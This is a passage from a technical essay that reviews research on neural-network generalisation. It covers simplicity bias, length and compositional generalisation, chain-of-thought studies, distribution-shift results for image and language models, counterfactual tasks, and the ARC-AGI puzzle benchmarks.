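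Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured this preference before any training. Their networks took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They estimated a function's complexity, K, from how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The probability of getting a function f fell steeply as its complexity rose:

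P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants. How steeply probability falls with complexity matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. There are about 2³⁰, or a billion, times as many functions of 50 bits as of 20 bits. If each 50-bit function is a billion times less likely than each 20-bit function, the two groups have the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this balance in ordinary networks. With a weaker preference for simple functions, the complex ones would have the higher total probability.

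To test whether a preference for simple functions helps networks generalise, researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. They weakened the preference in some networks by starting them from much larger random weights. These networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but they made significantly more errors than the others on the test inputs when the true function was simple. When it was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. The weakened preference still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but that was not enough for the networks to learn simple functions as accurately as the others did.

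This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity causes generalisation within one small collection of inputs. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) adds the condition that the data must be simple in a similar sense, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

The simplest function that fits the training data can still be wrong. Suppose every ship in a set of photographs is on water and every lorry is on a road. The rule "blue at the bottom means ship" fits perfectly and is much simpler than any description of a ship. The rule also works on held-back photographs from the same set, but it fails on a ship in dry dock. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems are suspect for this reason. It recommends training a deliberately small network first. If that network succeeds, the data probably contain a shortcut like this.

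A preference for simplicity therefore helps outside the training distribution only if the training examples rule out the wrong rules that are simpler than the right one. In the ship example, adding a few photographs of ships in dry dock would help more than strengthening the preference for simplicity.

### Longer inputs

A test on longer inputs is harder to pass with a shortcut. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in a language called RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, an earlier small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do.

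For example, a network can copy a string with no repeated letters by finding the letter it has just written in the original string and writing the one that follows it. This rule works at any length, and networks trained on such strings could copy longer ones. If a letter occurs twice, the rule doesn't specify which occurrence to use, and networks trained on strings with repeats failed on longer ones. Networks trained on ordinary addition also failed on longer sums. They did much better when the researchers marked which digits belonged together and had the networks write the answer backwards, so that each carry was available when needed.

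On this account, "short" means short for a transformer. The length of a rule depends on the reference machine, as discussed earlier, and here that machine is the network's architecture. A rule that takes one line in an ordinary programming language may have no short equivalent in RASP-L.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. One is based on C-RASP, a relative of RASP whose programs count how many earlier positions meet a condition and compare the counts. Such a program can easily tell, for example, whether a string has more ones than zeros. For each task, the researchers trained 135 transformers (27 designs with five random starts each) on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They counted a task as solved if any one of these transformers scored above 90% at every size,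 on a scale where guessing scores zero.

C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. The networks failed on ten of the tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right ten times. C-RASP wrongly predicted success on two tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth. It can only count, so it also wrongly predicted failure on a task that required finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol and reporting what came next. Transformers can do this by directing their attention to matching content.

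One failure counts especially against the idea that training finds short rules. Parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones, has a very short rule in most languages. Yet when Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, accuracy on those same examples stayed between 50% and 59%. The researchers suspect that the main obstacle was finding a solution through training, since changing any single bit reverses the answer. Parity can be broken down into small steps, as found earlier, but that did not make it learnable here.

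The network's design also mattered. On single-type brackets with unlimited nesting, only one of the 135 networks succeeded up to length 256, and it had no built-in signal for each symbol's position. Other tasks needed such a signal, and no single way of providing it worked for all of them. Networks with access to the same kind of training data generalised differently because their inductive biases differed, which supports the view that the learner's machinery matters. But each task seemed to need a somewhat different bias, which is hard to reconcile with one compact preference that works everywhere.

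### New combinations of familiar parts

Another test puts familiar parts in new arrangements. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, require the training data to include every basic element and every way of combining elements, because otherwise the network may have no way to find the answer.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2018) tested whether recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, learn rules that they can apply to new commands. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs simple commands with actions, such as "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. The networks got more than 99% right on a random selection of unseen commands. In a harder test, "jump" appeared in training only by itself, while other verbs appeared in the full range of commands. The best network got only about 1% of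 the new "jump" commands right, although anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice".

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training and used a transformer. They trained it on a long series of small invented languages, and in each one it had to interpret new phrases from a few examples. Memorising the words' meanings did not help, because they changed each time. The trained network interpreted phrases in a new language correctly about as often as people did, roughly four times in five. A version for SCAN made almost no errors on the "jump" commands.

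This result resembles that of the earlier regression experiment, in which enough variety in the training tasks produced a general procedure. It shows that a standard network can learn to combine parts systematically, but the network still failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in training.

In the experiments with Sudoku-like puzzles described earlier, Gangloff and Hůla measured more precisely how much the network needs to be shown in training. They also tested pairs of rules that had never occurred in the same training puzzle, and varied whether a new rule's components appeared together in the training puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles the network solved.

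| What is new in the test | No information about the rules | Rules given as a code | Two solved puzzles given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of familiar rules | 65% | 99% | 95% |
| Pair of rules never used together | 63% | 68% | 82% |
| Rule with some pairs of components never seen together | 52% | 35% | 65% |
| Same rule, after training in which every such pair occurs | 57% | 79% | 91% |

The last two rows use the same test puzzles and network design and differ only in their training data. Accuracy with the code rose from 35% to 79%, so the outcome depended mostly on how well the training data covered the right pairs of components.

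Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the network relied on the code because the code was always available in training. It therefore never had to infer the rules from the grid, and had no alternative when the code contained an unfamiliar pair. To test this, they hid the code on half of the training examples. Accuracy in the third row rose from 35% to 59% without broader coverage. Better training can therefore make up for missing data, though here it did so only partly.

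### Writing out the steps

A language model can also combine familiar operations by writing them out one at a time before it answers. Researchers call this *chain-of-thought* reasoning. It might let a model solve long problems by repeating a short rule, or the written steps might only imitate solutions in the training data.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained very small language models from scratch to apply sequences of transformations to strings of letters, such as replacing every letter with a later one in the alphabet or rotating the letters' positions. The models were almost perfect on problems like those in training. Accuracy fell almost to zero on new combinations of the transformations, and it also collapsed when the strings or the chains of steps were a different length from those in training.

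Some models gave the right answer after writing a wrong intermediate step. This could happen because shifting the letters and rotating them gives the same result in either order. A little extra training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training merely extends the range of familiar problems.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They argue that the model reuses a single step rule. At each step it reads the current state, applies one operation and writes the new state, so a longer problem requires more uses of the rule but no new rule. They prove a bound of this form:

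error on the whole task ≤ C × k × (sum of the errors at each step)

Here k is the number of tokens the model writes in one step, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps. The bound assumes that the model's training data covered each kind of step, but not necessarily the whole sequence. If the steps differ from those in training, a further term weakens the bound.

For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. The problems involved operations such as reversing a string or removing duplicates, and those used for training all had three steps. The last row of the table shows what the accuracy per step would have to be if every step were equally reliable and any error made the answer wrong.

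| Steps in the test problem | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with written steps | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Accuracy without written steps | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |
| Implied accuracy per written step | 99.8% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 97.5% |

Writing out the steps helps the model a great deal, and it clearly reuses something it learned. But if it had applied the same rule equally reliably throughout, its accuracy on nine-step problems would have been about 98%, not 79%, so the individual steps must have become harder. One likely reason is that a nine-step problem starts with a longer list of operations than any problem in training, which makes even the first step somewhat unfamiliar.

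Accuracy also depended on what the model wrote down at each step. It normally wrote the current string and the operations that remained. When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68% in experiments where one operation had appeared only in single-step training.

The two studies reach different conclusions, but both sets of results fit the idea that a model can reuse a step it has learned well and fails when the step itself is unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues' models learned everything from a narrow set of problems, while Qwen3-4B began with broad pretraining. Outsiders don't fully know what that pretraining contained, but the model may already have learned how to follow a list of instructions. Large commercial models also benefit from written steps. GPT-5, for example, solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks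 when it could reason before answering.

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A network can also predict well over a wide range of cases without learning the rule that a scientist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits of planets in new systems very accurately. According to Newton, a single law determines all these paths:

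F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them; G is a constant. To test whether the network had learned this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the forces, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned different rules for different groups of cases.

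The experiment tests the network on forces, but the network didn't need the concept of force to predict orbits accurately. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with gravity. The network might therefore have learned a fairly compact rule for orbits that is useless for predicting forces. Such a rule would still limit how far the network could generalise, because it wouldn't cover tides or falling apples, which Newton's law also describes.

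In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) looked inside small networks that produce the same picture in different ways. Each network draws one picture by giving the colour of every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and a program varied the networks behind them over many generations. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. It reproduced the picture almost exactly, but changing its weights mostly distorted the image in meaningless ways.

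The *fractured entangled representation* hypothesis is that ordinary training often stores one concept in several disconnected pieces and mixes it with unrelated concepts. If this also happens in large models, a model could score well on familiar tasks but have no single concept of symmetry, for example, to apply to a new task. The evidence comes from tiny networks that each learned one picture. Training on a single picture of a skull does little to make a network represent the mouth separately from the rest of the skull. Training on thousands of skulls with open and closed mouths might produce a better-organised network.

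The *quanta model* applies a similar idea to whole collections of skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, roughly in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the probability that a prediction needs the k-th most useful skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α is a positive constant. If each missing skill adds the same error whenever a prediction needs it, then after the network has learned the first n skills:

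remaining error ∝ sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α) / α

With α = 1, doubling the number of skills a network has learned halves the remaining error. The network may learn each skill suddenly, but its total error falls smoothly because there are so many skills. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with small parity tasks, each using a few bits of the input. Their network learned each task abruptly, starting with the most common, while its average error fell smoothly.

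The quanta model uses thousands of narrow abilities to explain the smooth improvement that researchers often observe as language models grow, which can also look like steady progress in one general ability. However, Michaud and colleagues chose toy tasks where learning one did not help with the others. When they grouped a language model's predictions by which weights mattered to them, they found some recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered list. A model could still use shared machinery to learn those skills, and the error curve alone cannot show whether it does.

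## What decides how much performance falls away from the training data?

The small networks in the previous section learned from data that researchers made themselves, but large pretrained models learn from far more data than anyone can inspect. Researchers can still train many versions of a model that differ in one respect, such as its design or data source, and see which differences affect performance on unfamiliar material.

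### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 trained models, most of them image classifiers. They tested each on images like those in its training and on images that differed in some way. For example, a model might learn from satellite photographs taken up to 2013 and then face photographs taken from 2016 onwards. On a suitable scale, the two scores usually fell close to a straight line:

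Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted images) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on ordinary images) + b

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a is 1 and b is −0.4, a model that gets 80% of ordinary images right should get about 67% of the shifted ones right, and a model that gets 95% should get about 89%. On a remake of the standard ImageNet test, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models.

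Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more examples from the same source only moved it along the line. Nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the label of the most similar stored image, lay on the same line as deep networks in tests on CIFAR-10, another standard image collection. The deep networks scored higher on both kinds of image, but no higher on the shifted ones than their ordinary scores predicted. This counts against the idea that some of these designs found a rule that holds everywhere while others only stored examples. However, most of the shifts were mild, with the same kinds of object photographed elsewhere or by other people.

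The line also has exceptions. In one test, models learned to spot tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and were then tested on samples from a new hospital, which prepared and scanned its slides differently. Among models that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95%. These models must have learned different rules that worked equally well on the familiar slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can reverse, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst elsewhere, if some training labels are wrong and the images contain many irrelevant features.

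### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to rise well above the line on several tests at once. It learned from 400 million web images and the text that accompanied them. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, measured its advantage as

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy that the line predicts

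Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points on the remade ImageNet test, while CLIP lost about six. A CLIP model that scored 75% on the original test would therefore score about 69% on the new one. The line predicts about 63%, so the model's effective robustness would be about six points.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested which of them explained its advantage. They recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network with the captions and another with the usual category labels. Both stayed roughly on the old line, so learning from language was not the cause. They also trained a network on varied web images with the captions reduced to simple labels, and it performed much like CLIP. Since earlier work had shown that more images of the same kind only move a model along the line, the remaining explanation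 was the variety of the images rather than their number.

Varied training images could help a network recognise drawings in two ways. Seeing many different dogs might give it a general concept of a dog that also covers drawings, or the web images might simply include plenty of drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and CLIP's accuracy hardly fell. This seemed to favour a general concept but did not rule out the other explanation, because they had removed only close matches and about 11 million other sketches, paintings and similar pictures were still in the data.

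Some of the same researchers then did a stricter experiment, reported in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They built a classifier to tell photographs from artistic renditions and used it to assemble a training set of only photographs. Each CLIP model in the table trained on about 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
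|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When the training set contained no renditions, the model's accuracy on them fell by more than half. The relative loss stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. Most of the apparent out-of-distribution generalisation depended on training images in the same style as the test images.

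However, the network did not need to see a sketch of every object, because it could combine what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about, say, cats. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested CLIP on sketches of objects that it had seen only in other styles. Accuracy was 19.5% after training on photographs alone, and 36.9% when training also included varied images in other styles, among them sketches of different objects. When training included sketches of the tested objects, accuracy reached at most 44.3%, so the broader data closed about 70% of the gap.

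### Architecture and data in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran a similar comparison on language models. They measured loss, which is higher the less probable a model finds the correct text or answer. Loss on a set of test questions followed loss on general text along a curve:

test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses a model can reach with its training data, and K and κ come from fitting the curve. The researchers used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They varied the training text, the network's design and size, how text is split into tokens, the context length and the training algorithm's settings.

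One comparison was between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. The table gives the average loss on five tests for versions with about 420 million weights, each trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Training text | Llama | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (a mixed collection, without copyrighted material) | 4.68 | 4.70 |
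| C4 (general web pages) | 4.78 | 4.75 |

Changing the design altered the average by at most 0.16, while changing the training text altered it by up to 0.87. More than half of FineWeb-Edu's advantage over the other two sources comes from one test, MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Models trained on C4 did slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. The data seem to have mattered mainly by covering the subject of the test, not by making the models better at everything.

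These results favour data over architecture, but they are weaker evidence against a core. Llama and Mamba both learn by gradient descent to predict the next token, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that such designs may have very similar inductive biases. If they do, comparing them can't show that those shared biases have no effect. The researchers mention one training method that adds layers to the network as it learns, and this did change how loss on text translated into performance on tests.

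The comparison also ignores how much data a model needs to reach a given loss, which Chollet and Byrnes expect a core to reduce. A new kind of learner that reached a given loss with a hundredth of the text could lie on the same curve as Llama, because the curve only relates one loss to another. An average over knowledge tests can also hide differences on particular tasks. In the experiments with longer inputs described earlier, networks that used different methods to mark each symbol's position differed in how well they generalised.

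### When good scores stop carrying over

People often choose a language model by its scores on familiar material. In *Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks*, Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues (2026) checked whether this works for the narrow task of finding words that refer to times or events. In "Monday the company announced a merger", these are "Monday" and "announced". They combined six models with seven styles of prompt, ranked the 42 combinations on sentences from news reports, and then tested them on different material.

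Combinations that did better on the news sentences usually also did better when the researchers reworded the sentences, used whole documents or asked for times and events together. Their advantage was much less likely to hold on hospital notes. For events, the ranking on hospital notes correlated negatively with the other rankings, and the models missed 67% to 80% of the events. Larger models did better on reworded sentences and long documents, but not significantly better on new subject matter or the combined task.

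Part of the models' failure on the hospital notes may come from a different definition of the task, not just different vocabulary. The annotators of the notes also counted illnesses, tests and treatments as events, which the news annotators generally did not. Surprisingly, giving the models worked examples from the news helped them with the hospital notes as well.

### Familiar problems with changed rules

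Researchers can also change a rule and tell the model the new one. A model that has learned a general procedure should be able to apply it under the new rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

In the arithmetic test, models added two-digit numbers in different bases. In base nine, 27 + 62 = 100, because 7 + 2 is nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1, and the next column, 1 + 2 + 6, also adds up to nine. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right when it wrote out its steps, depending on how many worked examples it was given first.

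| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| One | 97% | 48% | 100% | 26% | 49% |
| Four | 99% | 80% | 100% | 68% | 71% |
| Sixteen | 100% | 88% | 100% | 87% | 89% |

GPT-4 failed even though it understood the instruction. When asked for the next number in base 9, it answered correctly 90% of the time. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. This suggests that it relied partly on examples that were common in its training data.

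But the last row is hard to explain by recitation alone. Sixteen examples cover a tiny fraction of the possible sums, yet they raised GPT-4's accuracy in base nine from 39% to 88%. GPT-4 seems to have had a procedure for addition that it could adapt, though not reliably from a description. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They did not test people, but they suppose that people might also do worse at first and could manage with enough time.

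*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made smaller changes. Researchers at Apple turned school arithmetic questions into templates, varied the names and numbers, and in some versions added an irrelevant remark. The models of the time did worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when the remark was added.

Some altered problems are harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Suppose Anna pays £11 for four pens at £2 each and a notebook. To work out what she would have paid for six pens and the notebook, a model must first infer that the notebook cost £3. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that base-nine addition requires no such inference, because the prompt gives everything the model needs. GPT-4o scored 93% on a set of arithmetic problems with no hidden value to infer and 69% on a set with one. All seven other models also did worse when they had to infer something. Inferring the hidden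 value adds a step, so we would expect some of the loss from any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

More recent models still have trouble with hypothetical questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on what would follow if some fact about the world were different. All were far from perfect, though they did better on scientific and technical questions. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 14.5% for drifting from the premise back to the real world and 49.3% for leaving gaps in the chain of causes. These open-ended questions are a poor substitute for arithmetic in base nine, where a short rule determines every answer.

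Accuracy can fall even when a change leaves the question intact. *At the Edge of Understanding* adds typing errors to MMLU questions. With one wrong character in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model. The web is full of typing errors, so the training data for these models must have included many of them. Training on a kind of variation evidently doesn't guarantee that the variation won't lower a model's accuracy.

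### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, tested several models built for chain-of-thought reasoning on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

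The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not prevent this failure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to carry out a procedure.

Alex Lawsen replied that much of the collapse came from the test. A solution for 13 discs has 8,191 moves. At ten tokens a move, it would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Another puzzle, about pairs of people crossing a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the scoring counted the models' answers to those versions as failures. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that printed the moves for a large tower.

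The river-crossing objection is decisive for those versions of the puzzle. The objection about length only partly succeeds, because some models already failed with around ten discs, and those solutions would have fitted within the output limit. But the share of puzzles solved completely can collapse even if the models' reasoning doesn't. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve 88% of seven-disc puzzles, 36% of ten-disc puzzles and almost no 15-disc puzzles. Such accumulated errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew harder.

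A model that writes the program correctly has the general rule in a compact form, even if it can't apply the rule itself, move by move, for a thousand moves. Few people could do that without a mistake either. The puzzles therefore measure how reliably the models of 2025 could execute a long procedure more than whether they had learned one.

### Learning from examples or from results

After pretraining, developers can improve a model in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for right answers it produces itself. If the choice between them changes how well the same network generalises, then generalisation depends on more than the pretraining data.

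Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a model navigating city streets was trained with compass directions, such as "north", and tested with relative ones, such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy with relative directions from about 81% to 92%, while further supervised training reduced it to about 1%. In a card game where the value of the picture cards changed, reinforcement learning again raised accuracy and supervised training again reduced it, but the effects were much smaller.

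The training method clearly mattered here, but this does not fully separate the effect of the learner from the effect of its data. Under reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, including many that no human example would contain, so changing the method also changes the data. The model also needed some supervised training first, because without it the answers were not in a usable form.

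Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics alone and then tested them in other areas (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). Models trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained on example solutions often lost some. This modestly supports Amodei's claim that practice on tasks with checkable answers helps with other tasks.

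However, reinforcement learning does not reliably teach a model to put a stated rule ahead of a remembered one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained this way on problems whose rules contradicted common knowledge. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models tended to revert to common knowledge. Both models are small, so these results are only weak evidence about the largest models.

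### Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems seem to offer a test that training data cannot spoil, because nobody can have memorised a solution that no one has found. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had done useful work by finding existing papers that he had missed, but it had not discovered new proofs.

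AI systems have also produced new results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. In 2025 it was applied to the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the best then known, so the arrangement could not have been in its training data.

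Yet a new answer doesn't always require a new kind of reasoning. Mathematicians have written a great deal about sphere arrangements and how to find them. A system might reach an unknown result by combining familiar methods in an untried order, or by trying far more possibilities than a person could. Such a problem is a new combination of known parts. Solving it rules out simple recitation, but broad data and extensive search could explain the success just as well as a compact core could.

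A proof that needed a concept absent from the literature would be stronger evidence for a core, though mathematicians might disagree about whether the concept was new. Researchers would also need to fix the list of problems in advance and report every failure. If a system attempted a thousand problems and they announced only the five it solved, readers would learn little about how well it copes with unfamiliar mathematics. Researchers could also train a model only on mathematics written before a certain date and ask it for results that came later. They would then know what the model had read and which ideas it still had to find.

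## Static puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019, Chollet released his first collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to give people and machines problems that were new to both and needed little prior knowledge. A harder collection, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The puzzles in both are static, meaning the solver sees everything at once and only has to return an answer.

### How a puzzle works

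Each puzzle usually contains two to five pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the output for a new input. A grid has at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, illustrate the format with a puzzle about holes. A simplified version could go like this:

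1. In the first example, a key at the top of the input shows a red rectangle with one hole and a green rectangle with two. Below it are a large grey shape with one hole and a small grey shape with two. In the output, the large shape is red and the small one is green.
2. In the second example, the key shows a yellow rectangle with one hole and a blue rectangle with two. This time the small grey shape has one hole and the large one has two. In the output, the small shape is yellow and the large one is blue.
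3. In the test grid, the key shows a green rectangle with one hole and a red rectangle with two. Below it are a tall grey shape with two holes and two short ones with one hole each.

Each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, so in the test the tall shape becomes red and the short ones green. The first example alone would also fit other rules, such as large shapes turning red or one hole always meaning red, but the second example rules these out. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, since there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to colour even a 10 × 10 grid.

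The rule can be stated in one sentence, but the solver has to notice that the rectangles in the key stand for something else. According to Chollet and colleagues, leading AI systems were especially poor at this. Other ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules or require a series of steps that each depend on the last, whereas most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one transformation, such as "objects fall down".

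### Core knowledge and secret puzzles

The puzzles are meant to require only *core knowledge*, the basic concepts that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects, counting, symmetry and goals. They don't require language or facts about the world, and a public training set introduces machines to the concepts they need. Core knowledge is different from the core in the existence claim, which is a mechanism for learning rather than a set of concepts.

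This makes the comparison between people and machines fairer but doesn't make their prior knowledge equal. A child's concept of an object comes from years of seeing and handling things, while a program's may be a few lines of code that find connected cells of the same colour.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, and 100 private puzzles for scoring competition entries. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a separate *semi-private* set, because testing a model means sending the puzzles to the company that runs it. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private and 120 semi-private puzzles.

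Entrants could learn something about even the private puzzles from their scores. Chollet and colleagues estimate that four competitions returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 puzzles. A single score reveals very little, but entrants could keep changes that raised their scores and gradually fit their programs to those puzzles.

### How well people do

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the average online worker solved only 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

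For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions and paid them $115–150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, and a successful attempt took a median of 2.2 minutes. Experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles made no clear difference, which suggests that solving the puzzles doesn't depend on specialised training.

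The designers accepted a puzzle only if at least two people could solve it, at least in part, so the human score of 100% that people often quote describes a group. Vahdati and colleagues put the average individual at 60%. Suppose nine people try each puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it. The probability that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4⁹ − (9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸) ≈ 99.6%

Such a group could solve almost every puzzle even though each member fails four in ten. An AI system that scores 70% therefore does much worse than the group but better than the average participant.

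### From brute force to test-time training

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles using *brute-force program search*, which tries many combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduces all the example outputs. Combined, that year's entries solved 49%, mostly by similar methods. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the private set might be solvable without much abstract reasoning, and they designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this kind of search.

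Language models became more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-1 was still about 34%. It rose above 50% in the 2024 competition, largely because of *test-time training*, in which a network already trained on many puzzles trains again on the examples in each new puzzle, so its weights change before it answers.

A few examples are too few for ordinary training, so the solver makes altered copies. Rotations and reflections give eight versions of a puzzle, and swapping colours gives many more. The solver has to change every grid in the puzzle in the same way. If it rotates them all a quarter turn clockwise, the rule "objects fall down" becomes "objects move left", which makes an equally good puzzle. After training, the solver can run the network on several versions of the test grid, reverse the changes in the outputs and choose the most common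 answer.

*ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports that the extra training raised the number of puzzles solved from 5 to 29 in an experiment by Akyürek and colleagues (2024). The best prize-winning entry of 2024, from the ARChitects team, scored 53.5%. These results suggest that adapting to each puzzle added something that larger pretrained models of the time lacked. But the adapting network had already learned from many similar puzzles, so the results don't show that broad training was unnecessary.

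### The cost of high scores

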